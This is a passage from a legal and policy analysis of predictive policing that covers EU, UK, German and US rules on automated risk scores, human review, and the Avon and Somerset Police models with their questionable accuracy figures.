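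Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour, location or movements. A risk score for a named person fits this definition. So does a flag for an unusual route, because the number plate can be traced to the car's owner. The Alder Street map doesn't, because it evaluates squares rather than people. Article 11 would therefore not apply to the map even if software sent patrol cars to the squares without human oversight, unless a square was small enough to identify a single household.

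The directive doesn't define "solely". On a narrow reading, the prohibition wouldn't cover a decision that an officer approved with one click. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view of similar wording in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency in the case.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

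The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The Court held that a credit score can meet these conditions. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA did automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Since the score played a "determining role", calculating it was itself an automated decision.

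The Court reached this result without examining how carefully bank employees read applications. It was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

### Whether SCHUFA applies to police scores

The SCHUFA ruling interprets the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, but there is a good argument for reading the two laws alike. The EU adopted them on the same day, with the same definition of profiling and almost the same wording on automated decisions. An officer who nearly always follows a score is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA.

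The argument about a gap in protection is weaker for the police, because a force that calculates and uses its own score has both the power to decide and the information to explain the result. The Court also wanted to protect people's right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the directive does not list this among the things police must disclose on request. The ruling would fit best where one body supplies a score and another acts on it, for example when a company scores people for a local police force.

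DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw wider consequences in the ruling on the day it was issued, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that somebody else makes.

VioGén shows how hard the test would be to apply. If Spanish officers really keep the software's risk level in 95 per cent of cases, that is close to the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. But the officer has already judged every indicator on the form, whereas nobody at the bank contributed to the credit score. The Court gave no percentage at which a score becomes decisive. Even if VioGén's score were an automated decision, Spain could authorise it by law with suitable safeguards.

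Article 7 of the directive may better protect people whom police flag. As far as possible, officers must distinguish facts from personal assessments and, when they pass on personal data, include what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete and reliable the data are. A tip like the one the Montana sergeant received, which named "indicators" of trafficking without the transactions behind them, would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

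### Meaningful human involvement in British law

The United Kingdom's *Data Protection Act 2018* has separate rules for the police. Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this definition, which took full effect on 5 February 2026.

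Suppose an officer confirms 200 risk scores in an hour, and each confirmation puts someone on a list for home visits. That leaves 18 seconds per person, too little time to open a case file. A court would have good grounds to find that the officer was not meaningfully involved, even though the officer could have rejected any of the scores. If the officer had read each file and removed people whose offences were old, a court would probably accept the list.

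Parliament introduced this stricter definition but also relaxed the rule that uses it. Police previously could not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised it. Now they generally can, as long as they give the person affected information about the decision and allow them to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

| | EU, GDPR | EU, police | UK, police since February 2026 |
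|---|---|---|---|
| General rule for solely automated decisions | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed with safeguards |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal, or significant | Adverse legal, or similarly significant and adverse |
| Main exceptions | A contract, a law or explicit consent | A law with safeguards | Sensitive data: prohibited without a law or explicit consent |
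| Meaning of "solely" | Includes a score on which someone else relies heavily | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement |

Sensitive data include ethnic origin, religion, health and biometric identification. A system that uses a person's address instead of their ethnicity may avoid the stricter rule, although the two can be closely linked.

Police can also withhold the safeguards, for example if providing them would prejudice the prevention of crime. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Officers might therefore visit people on the list before anyone has properly reviewed their scores, including people whom a later review would remove. The people they visit might never learn the reason.

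A minister can change what counts as meaningful human involvement without a new Act, by making regulations that Parliament must approve. A future government could use them to require that reviewers see the underlying records, or to declare that clicking to confirm is enough.

Official guidance has been slow to follow. In July 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO, still described the old prohibition on its page for police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, with a notice that the guidance was under review. The law firm Kennedys reported in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* that the regulator planned to publish new guidance on automated decisions in spring 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that reviewers should treat review as more than a formality, act promptly and be qualified for the task. These standards are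 sensible, but a police force still has to work out how many minutes and which records they require.

### Predictions that the EU AI Act bans

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some predictions outright, whoever makes the final decision. Article 5(1)(d) applies if all of these are true:

- Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
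- The system assesses individual people.
- It assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
- It does so solely by profiling the person or by assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

In the Law Enforcement Directive, "solely" concerns whether a person takes part in the decision, whereas in the AI Act it concerns what the prediction is based on. A police force therefore cannot make a banned score lawful just by having an officer approve it.

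The Act's preamble states that police should judge people on their actual behaviour, and that characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car cannot justify a prediction by themselves.

The ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. That assessment must already rest on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "already" means that the facts must exist before the software is used. A detective may use AI to help assess a suspect after finding a fingerprint, but may not start with only a high score and look for facts afterwards.

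The Commission's interpretation may be more generous. The law firm Freshfields summarises it in *EU AI Act unpacked 25* and gives the example of AI that profiles suspicious behaviour in a crowd. This is permitted if people meaningfully review the output on the basis of objective, verifiable facts linked to the potentially criminal behaviour. But in a crowd, the human assessment may not begin until after the software's alert. One way to reconcile the example with the Act is to treat the behaviour itself as the objective, verifiable fact. This works better if a camera records someone trying car doors than if it records someone only walking slowly.

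The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude location-based crime predictions from the ban. According to Freshfields, this exclusion no longer applies if someone uses the location data to profile a person.

Three invented systems illustrate the law's distinctions. The Alder Street map ranks squares by past burglaries. The Northgate list scores every adult in a town for their risk of committing burglary, using their age, address, debts and type of car. The Mill Lane tool helps detectives investigate a burglary after they have found two suspects' fingerprints on the broken window. It compares the break-in with the suspects' earlier burglaries.

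| Condition | Alder Street map | Northgate list | Mill Lane tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses individual people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts or assesses the risk of an offence | Only for places | Yes | Arguably, by assessing past involvement |
| Rests solely on profiling or personality | No | Yes | No, because of the fingerprints |
| Supports an assessment already based on facts | Not relevant | No | Yes |
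| Result | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |

Small changes could alter these results. If police gave extra points to everyone living in a marked square on the Alder Street map, they would be using location data to profile people. If detectives ran the Mill Lane tool on every resident before finding any fingerprints, they could no longer rely on the exception.

The hardest case is a version of the Northgate list that uses criminal records, as the English force's score does. A conviction is a verifiable fact about an earlier crime, but it doesn't link the person to a new one, and using it to predict behaviour fits the definition of profiling. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, and tools that assess past criminal behaviour, so legislators evidently expected police to keep using some of these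 tools.

A vendor could exploit this uncertainty by adding one verifiable fact to a model that otherwise relies on profiling. The Act sets no minimum weight for such a fact. A court could decide that a fact with hardly any effect on the score doesn't count, but a police force buying the system cannot rely on that.

The ban therefore doesn't cover all predictive policing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. In early 2026 the Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

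### What reviewers must be able to do

Person-based systems that the ban doesn't cover usually fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions tools that assess a person's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. A supplier can exempt some listed systems from the high-risk rules by showing that they do only minor or preparatory work. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so calling a risk score "advisory" doesn't exempt it.

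The AI Act's list of police uses concerns people, so a map of burglary risk appears to fall outside both the list and the Act's ban. A European police force could therefore replace the sergeant at Alder Street with automatic dispatch without having to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight. Warren and colleagues rated the equity risk of such maps as high.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

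The police force that uses the system has separate duties under *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A force that assigned oversight to an untrained clerk would break Article 26 even if the system had a well-designed override button and the supplier had complied with Article 14.

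VioGén lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement that people be able to override a system's output. The ministry could answer that the article requires this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that missing a danger is worse than giving unnecessary protection. It could also argue that VioGén isn't AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only apply rules written entirely by people. VioGén uses fixed weights, but its developers derived them from data on past cases, so the point could be argued either way.

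Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to check a result only when it comes from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and there is no similar requirement for risk scores. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate.

The EU planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for person-based police systems now start on 2 December 2027.

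Systems already on the market by then generally need to comply only if someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that sells a risk score to one police force in 2027 could therefore sell the same model to another force in 2029 under the same grace period, as long as the design stays the same. Residents could then be subject to a newly installed score for more than a year before anyone had to meet Articles 14 and 26.

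### The passenger data ruling

The Court of Justice had already set a more demanding standard for flags on airline passengers. In June 2022 it ruled on the EU directive on passenger data (case C-817/19), under which national units compare passengers' data with databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must review every match individually "by non-automated means" before passing it on for action.

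For such a review, the Court requires member states to give staff clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. Staff must also check that a match isn't discriminatory and keep records so that others can verify that their work was lawful. If the human review and the software disagree, the human review takes priority.

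The EU's own figures made the need for individual review clear. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by automated processing had been wrongly matched, so precision before review was no more than about 17 per cent. Staff rejected many matches, but the figures don't include how many correct ones they also rejected.

The Court also held that the directive doesn't allow self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. If staff cannot find out why a program produced a match, they may be unable to review it properly, and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court. The ruling goes further than the AI Act, which permits machine learning in high-risk systems but requires suppliers to make the output interpretable.

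The Court was interpreting a directive on air travel, so the ruling does not directly govern police risk scores. But the Court relied on the rights to privacy, data protection and an effective remedy, which also apply to people whom police score. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a flag leading to a home visit needs at least as careful a review as a flag leading to questions at an airport.

### German limits on the analysis itself

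Even careful human review at the end of the process doesn't resolve the concern that led Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to restrict police data analysis. On 16 February 2023, the court ruled on laws from Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine and search their databases automatically. Hesse's police were already using hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software. Officers started the searches and read the results, so people were involved throughout.

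The court found two separate intrusions into a person's right to control information about themselves. First, police use data for a new purpose, such as when a search about drugs returns a witness's details from a burglary file. Second, linking records can create knowledge that none of them contained. Ten harmless entries in different databases may together reveal someone's friends, habits and movements.

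The severity of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. Searching a few records for a known suspect's name is relatively mild. Combining large amounts of data about people who have done nothing wrong is much more serious, especially if software rates how dangerous someone is. An analysis that only identifies risky places, without producing information about individuals, is less serious. The court allowed for self-learning systems in police work only with special procedural safeguards, because the systems' results may be hard to trace.

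The legal threshold rises with the seriousness of the intrusion. For a far-reaching analysis, police need sufficiently specific signs of a danger to something particularly important, such as a person's life. Legislators can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and the methods. The court found the powers in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they allowed broad analysis to prevent many kinds of crime without requiring specific enough signs of danger. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own.

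This reasoning would stop most of the analysis behind the Northgate list before any officer reviewed a score, because the police would have no specific danger in mind when they combined the records of every adult in town. Under the British rules, by contrast, much would depend on what the officer did with the score.

Hesse rewrote its provision in 2023. Bavaria introduced a power to analyse data across police databases in 2024, and the civil rights organisation GFF challenged it before the Constitutional Court in 2025. Baden-Württemberg passed a similar law in 2025, and the federal interior ministry drafted powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police that year. The 2023 ruling has therefore not ended such analysis in Germany, but states that want a powerful tool must define in law which data it may use and what danger justifies its use.

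### Reasonable suspicion in the United States

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures applies when police stop someone. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that an officer may briefly stop a person on less evidence than an arrest requires, but must be able to justify the stop with specific facts rather than a hunch. The test is whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion, regardless of whether a person reviewed a computer's output.

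A forecast for a place cannot by itself provide reasonable suspicion. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in an area of expected criminal activity doesn't justify a stop on its own. The location is still relevant, and in that case it helped justify stopping a man who ran when he saw the police. An officer could mention that Alder Street was marked on the map, but would also need a specific reason to suspect the man with the backpack.

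The map adds little evidence about any one person. The forecast for the Alder Street square was 0.023 burglaries that day. If 400 people passed through the square and any burglar was among them, the average chance that each person would commit a burglary there would be about 1 in 17,000. Seeing the man test a back door would be far stronger evidence than the square's rank.

Federal appeals judges disputed the value of predictive policing in *United States v. Curry* (2020). Officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots while patrolling an area with recent shootings, and stopped several men walking nearby without grounds to suspect any of them in particular. The court ruled the stop unconstitutional. One dissenting judge defended predictive policing as a way to protect high-crime neighbourhoods, while a judge in the majority warned that it could perpetuate racial bias. The case concerned an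 emergency response rather than a specific algorithm, so it didn't settle how much weight a forecast should carry as evidence.

Flags for individuals are harder to classify. They resemble tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous tip that a young man had a gun did not justify searching him, although it correctly described his clothes and location. The tip also had to be reliable about the crime. Likewise, a flag that correctly describes a car's route from Houston to the border region does not show that the driver is smuggling anything.

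*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is more helpful to the police. A deputy checked a truck's number plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because it was reasonable to infer that the owner was driving. The majority accepted that officers may rely on probabilities, but noted that the deputy knew facts about this particular truck and its owner.

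A pattern flag has no equivalent of the revoked licence. But if an agency could show that 85 per cent of drivers with a certain pattern carried contraband, a court might well find reasonable suspicion. If only 1 per cent did, the argument would be much weaker. There is no set percentage at which suspicion becomes reasonable. A judge could assess the agency's figures only if the agency disclosed them.

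Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may make a stop based on another department's bulletin without knowing the underlying facts, as long as that department had reasonable suspicion. A local deputy could therefore rely on a federal analyst's request without seeing the data if the analyst had reasonable suspicion. But if the analyst had only an unexplained score, the deputy's ignorance of that would not make the stop lawful.

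In practice, police can often make a stop without relying on a prediction for suspicion. *Whren v. United States* (1996) allows officers to stop a driver for a traffic violation whatever their real motive. This is why the legality of a stop requested by the Border Patrol could depend on whether the driver had drifted out of a lane. The violation justifies only the traffic stop, so an officer needs further grounds to hold the driver longer for a drug investigation.

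### Federal and state rules on AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. Under these rules, AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them. They must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate.

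Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The rules don't cover national security systems or, in general, local police forces that buy their own software. They could apply to a federal programme that flags drivers, but the agency might argue that the human oversight requirement doesn't apply because an analyst's judgement, not the flag, was the principal basis for each stop.

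State law can apply to local police. One of two relevant laws Virginia passed in 2025 requires a human to make decisions on matters such as pretrial release, prosecution and sentencing, even if an AI tool makes a recommendation or prediction. The law doesn't list patrols or roadside stops.

The other Virginia law regulates number plate readers. An alert is not reasonable suspicion by itself. Before stopping a vehicle, an officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's features match the entry in the database. Confirming the match is useful when the alert is for a stolen car, because the officer can catch an error if the camera misread a letter. If the alert were for an unusual travel pattern, the same check would confirm only that the officer had found the right car.

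## Disclosure, audits and remedies

Rules such as Virginia's help a driver only if someone can find out whether the police followed them. How much they help also depends on who sees a system's records, how soon, and what those people can do about a problem. Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and the surrounding area in south-west England, is an unusually well-documented example because journalists obtained hundreds of pages of records about its predictions.

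In June 2026, the journalists Wilding and Burgess published *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. They counted at least 23 models at Avon and Somerset Police, including forecasts of who would commit burglary, go missing, fail to turn up in court or suffer domestic abuse. *Data science*, a page on the force's website, puts the number of models deployed since 2013 at 40 to 50. Wilding wrote for Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation, Liberty, supports a legal case against the force, and Burgess wrote for Wired.

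### Two models that nobody could reconstruct

Bristol City Council and the police launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It holds data on nearly half a million people, including police intelligence, housing status and mental health records. One model used these data to score children's risk of sexual exploitation, and from 2019 another scored their risk of criminal exploitation. Persistent absence from school raised a child's score for sexual exploitation, and the software also checked for links to known victims and likely abusers. Social workers used the scores to set priorities. Safeguarding staff in schools could see the scores through an app, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026).

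Gary Davies, the former police officer who led the project, recalls that staff mostly learned nothing new from the scores. The scores later got worse. The police wanted to score children in all five council areas they cover, but attempts to agree data sharing with the other councils stalled, so they used only their own records. Children the police had never recorded as victims or suspects were then unlikely to appear on the list. Council workers noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. One worker used to check all 30 names on the list methodically but gave up because it took too long.

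The council had stopped using both models by June 2023, after staff described them as "not fit for operational use". At about the same time, the non-profit Social Finance was reviewing the project and wanted to test the models, but it could not find their source code or the variables they used. Neither the council nor the police appears to hold any record of why use of the models ended.

Davies says the scores had little effect because staff neither understood nor valued them, and the council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. The workers' comments partly support these claims, since people who distrust a score are unlikely to follow it. But a low score may have led someone to look at another child first, and nobody can check this without the code and records.

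The public learned about these problems late. In 2021 a government advisory body criticised the project for relying on legal powers to gather sensitive data instead of building trust with residents. That report and the Social Finance review seem to have become public only after Wired requested them. The families of wrongly scored children could not act on the review in 2023, when council managers could.

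### Precision figures and a model the force never used

The police also gave Wired more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering the years 2017 to 2024. Eticas, which had earlier audited VioGén from outside, reviewed the scores and found that most of the models had low precision. One model, for predicting burglars, had precision below 10 per cent for more than three years, meaning that more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

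The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated process had kept testing it on an old data file that nobody had deleted. If so, the model's wrong flags harmed nobody. But the explanation casts doubt on the force's monitoring, because the tests had produced poor results for years and apparently nobody had read them and switched the tests off.

As in Plainfield, precision also has to be compared with chance. If one in 200 people in the database will soon commit a burglary, a list with a precision of 8 per cent is 16 times as precise as a random one. That might justify a letter with advice about drug treatment, but not a search of someone's home.

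Eticas made the stronger point that equal average risk scores do not rule out discrimination. The force had supplied a screenshot of an app that compared the average scores of White people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same average score and police flag 100 people in each. If 75 flags are correct in one group and only 50 in the other, police wrongly flag 25 people in the first group and 50 in the second, but the app would show no difference.

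### Checking the force's figures

A records request in June 2025 produced more recent numbers. Avon and Somerset Police's reply, *Predictive Data Science Models*, lists nine models in use. Three search police records for crimes wrongly classified as non-crimes, and the other six, shown in the table, score people. Recall is the share of actual cases that the model found. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all right and wrong predictions into one number, where 1 means the predictions are perfect and 0 means they are no better than guessing. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that the force reported.

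| What the model predicts | Precision | Recall | Published MCC | Highest possible MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child becomes a repeat victim of violence | 95.4% | 94.3% | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Child reoffends violently | 72.5% | 37.6% | 0.720 | 0.522 |
| Adult becomes a repeat victim of violence | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Adult reoffends violently | 98.5% | 99.6% | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| Person is linked to another incident as a vulnerable person | 90.4% | 62.8% | 0.903 | 0.753 |
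| Person reoffends | 75.5% | 33.9% | 0.712 | 0.506 |

The last model supplies the Offender Management App, which the force designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. Its published accuracy of 99.2 per cent means little, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The model identifies 33.9 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 75.5 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. Its errors make up 0.75 per cent of all predictions, which implies that about 1 per cent of people reoffend. Among 100,000 people, the model would flag about 440, of whom 330 would reoffend, and miss another 645 who would reoffend.

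Some of the figures cannot be right together. In any single test,

MCC ≤ √(precision × recall)

The force published 0.712 for the reoffending model, above the limit of 0.506. The published figures for four of the six models in the table exceed their limits, as do those for all three models that search for misclassified crimes. The force may have combined results from different tests or miscalculated. Averaging each measure over the same set of tests would not explain the gap, because the limit also applies to those averages.

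The near-perfect results for adult violence need checking too. The model supposedly finds 99.6 per cent of adults who reoffend violently, while the equivalent model for children finds 38 per cent. People are rarely so predictable, so an auditor would first check whether the test data already contained the answer, for example because the model had counted the offence it was meant to predict. Counts of right and wrong flags would help settle both questions, but the force said it does not record them.

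### The ethics group that had never met

In March 2016 the force's ethics committee advised caution about prediction. It wanted the force to ensure there was no bias and to tell the public how and why it was using the technology. The committee does not appear to have discussed the subject after 2017.

The force's website describes a separate data science ethics group that reviews each product and project and can refer it to the committee. A spokesperson told Wired that this group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues. But the group's job is to find such issues, and it cannot do that without meeting. Someone must have decided that scoring children for exploitation, partly on their mental health, raised no question the group needed to discuss. The force also says that a subject expert reviews each model before deployment, that it updates or turns off models with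 problems, and that it is now looking for an independent party to review its models.

The website also says all the force's models follow ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms. One of its eight principles is that a person must be able to challenge the result.

### John Pegram's access request

John Pegram leads a police accountability group in Bristol. In 2017 police arrested him at an anti-fascist protest for hitting an officer in the face, and a court convicted him of assault, although the officer conceded that the blow appeared accidental. He first heard of the Offender Management App in 2023.

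In early 2024 he asked the police how they were using his data, and they refused to say. He hired solicitors, and months later the police confirmed he was in the app but would not elaborate. In 2025 they told him he had no risk score, because they had not linked him to an offence in the past two years. That July his lawyers notified the force he intended to bring a legal challenge. He wants the force to remove his details and scrap the programme.

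Pegram needed lawyers and more than a year to learn that the force had not scored him, and he still doesn't know what else the app holds about him. People who have been scored may find it even harder to get an answer, because British law lets police withhold personal data if disclosing it would hamper the prevention or investigation of crime.

The police have an argument for refusing everyone who asks whether they have a score. If they told people without a score that they had none, refusing anyone else would reveal that they had one. The Data Protection Act partly solves this by letting people who are refused ask the data protection regulator, the ICO, to check whether the refusal was lawful. The regulator can look at the file without telling the person what is in it.

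Pegram could have guessed the answer himself from a list of the model's inputs. In April 2025 someone requested such a list for a related model, which predicts violent reoffending. Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* lists 91 inputs: 13 types of offence, each counted over seven periods. No input goes back more than 24 months, so an offence from 2017 would have stopped counting in 2019.

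The same request revealed that the force had never completed a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's privacy, for its Early Intervention App. The force promised to produce one and restricted the app to a minimal number of users in the meantime. An ethics group had never met, so the outside request did more to limit the app than the group did.

### When the answer depends on the question

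People who request records have to guess which terms the police use for their software. The June 2025 request for "predictive" models returned nine, with performance figures. A September 2025 request covered "AI technologies", including any audits and the data used for training. In its response, *Use of AI Technologies*, Avon and Somerset Police interpreted the term as standalone AI products and listed four, including Microsoft Copilot Chat. The force said it held no audits or performance reviews of AI systems and was not developing or training its own AI models.

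Both answers may be defensible under the force's own definitions, but someone who read only the second would conclude that the force made no predictions about people. The second answer also came more than six months after the request, since it mentions that the force stopped using one product in March 2026. The law normally allows 20 working days.

The website says that none of the force's predictive analytics assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime, but the force described the model in the last row of the table as measuring the "risk of reoffending".

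The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order a police force to answer a freedom of information request. In July 2025, the ICO ruled in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025) that the force had broken freedom of information law by leaving parts of a request about its reoffending model unanswered, and ordered it to respond. The order could only make the force disclose what it held, so it could not recover source code that nobody had kept.

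### What public registers contain on prediction

A public register would let residents read about a tool without first having to guess that it exists, but most registers leave out the police or hide their entries.

| Register | Must police contribute? | What the public can learn about police prediction |
|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | No | Two police records by September 2024, one of them for a prediction tool still in development |
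| Planned registry for police in England and Wales | The government expects it | Each tool's purpose, risks and safeguards, subject to exemptions |
| EU database of high-risk AI | Yes, under rules that start in December 2027 | Nothing directly, because police entries are in a non-public section |
| US federal AI inventories | Federal agencies only | Nothing about tools that only local police use |

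The UK made publication mandatory for central government in 2025, but not for police. The two police records come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024). By then, Avon and Somerset had been using prediction for years but had no record in the register.

One of the two records, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police*, shows how useful a good entry can be. It describes DARAT, a tool to predict further domestic abuse in the year after an incident. It lists the data and the developer, and names a detective chief inspector as senior responsible owner. It also reports that, under the developers' own definitions of risk, the existing questionnaire put only 47 per cent of cases in the right category, and an early version of DARAT did about 20 percentage points better.

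The entry also discloses that nobody had yet designed a way for people to appeal and that the developers still had to check the model for bias. They expected to require stronger evidence from an officer who wanted to lower a risk level than from one who wanted to raise it, a milder version of the Spanish rule. Lawyers and victims' groups could therefore object before the tool affected anyone, which was never possible with Bristol's models.

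The government has promised a registry specifically for police AI tools. Its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that entries will describe each tool's purpose and risks, but that disclosure should align with the exemptions in freedom of information law. The government "expects" chief constables to contribute and will act if they do not. *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*, from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), announced a first version of the registry for autumn 2026.

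Statewatch's *England and Wales* doubts that the registry will be complete, because police could cite investigations, commercial interests or national security to justify leaving tools out. Labels may also make listed tools hard to find. Avon and Somerset calls its Qlik Sense software "primarily" a visualisation tool, while academics who mapped AI in criminal justice list it under risk prediction. If the force used its own description in the registry, a resident searching for predictions might not find the software.

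The EU's AI Act will require suppliers and public authorities to register high-risk systems, including police risk scores. But police entries go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open, and they omit the description of a system's inputs and logic that the public section requires for other fields. A regulator could use the entries to find out which forces have a tool, but would have to ask each force how it works.

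The memorandum that sets US federal agencies' rules for high-impact AI also requires them to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. These inventories do not cover city police departments, so they do not help residents whose police buy patrol maps from SoundThinking.

### The Los Angeles review and other oversight bodies

The inspector general who reviewed predictive policing in Los Angeles worked for the civilian board that oversees the city's police, and he could examine internal files. His review was published in March 2019, after local activists had campaigned against the programmes. It found that officers had chosen LASER's "chronic offenders" inconsistently, and that nearly half of the people chosen had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police chief ended LASER the next month.

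The inspector general had lacked the data to judge PredPol, and it stayed in use for another year. The chief ended its use in April 2020, citing the budget pressure of the pandemic. The review may have made that decision easier, but it does not fully explain it.

Los Angeles and Bristol both stopped using predictive policing tools after a critical review or at about the same time as one. Los Angeles residents could read the reasons within weeks, while Bristol residents learned only after about three years that nobody had recorded the reasons for the decision.

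Police ethics committees can usually advise on a project but not stop it. The one in the West Midlands publishes its papers, which makes its advice harder to ignore. In a paper for the committee, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019) described a planned model to predict which people already known to police would commit their first seriously violent offence within 24 months. The developers later found a coding error that had made the model look much more accurate than it was, and the model did not go into use. Outsiders could follow this in the committee's papers, and when someone asked West Midlands Police for a list of its AI projects, the force pointed to those papers.

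The committee did not find the error, so the case is better evidence for the value of publication than for the technical skill of ethics committees. Still, having to present accuracy figures to a committee gives developers a reason to recheck them. Other forces are trying similar bodies. In November 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy) reported on a new panel of independent experts in Cambridgeshire.

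The council approval that Green recommends can give city councils more power, and it informs residents while refusal is still easy. But if a forecast arrives as a new feature in a records program the city already owns, the police may not think they have to bring it to the council.

In England and Wales, the College of Policing, which sets standards for the police, has begun testing tools that forces already use. Its chief executive, Andy Marsh, said it was examining about 100, some for prediction, and wanted those that work to spread "like wildfire". The college also hosts PoliceAI, a new national centre that will test products for accuracy and bias. The government has told PoliceAI not to judge whether using a tool is ethical, and has left that decision to chief officers.

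In 2019, as chief constable of Avon and Somerset Police, Marsh announced that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within a year. Residents therefore have good reason to want the college to publish its test results, including those for tools that fail. His record doesn't prove the college will be lenient, and he may know the weaknesses of such a programme from having run one.

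### Deleting records and going to court

Someone who cannot see a score may still be able to correct the records behind it. Warwickshire Police kept a record alleging that an eight-year-old boy with autism and ADHD had stamped on a stable worker's foot and made threats. The Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026) reports that, in September 2026, a court ruled that the force's refusal to delete the allegation breached the boy's right to private life and discriminated against him because of his disability. Another judge ordered Kent Police to delete a reference to common assault from a crime report, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*.

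Neither case was about a prediction. But Avon and Somerset's model counts offences linked to a person, so deleting a wrong link should lower the count the next time the model runs. Deleting the link would not undo a visit officers had already made because of the old score, and most people will never go to court over one entry in a police file.

Lawsuits have achieved more against police action than against algorithms. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office had used its list of likely offenders for about ten years when four residents sued in 2021. Deputies had often come to their homes at night and cited some of them for minor matters such as long grass. In the 2024 settlement, the sheriff admitted constitutional violations, paid the residents $105,000 and agreed never to restart the programme.

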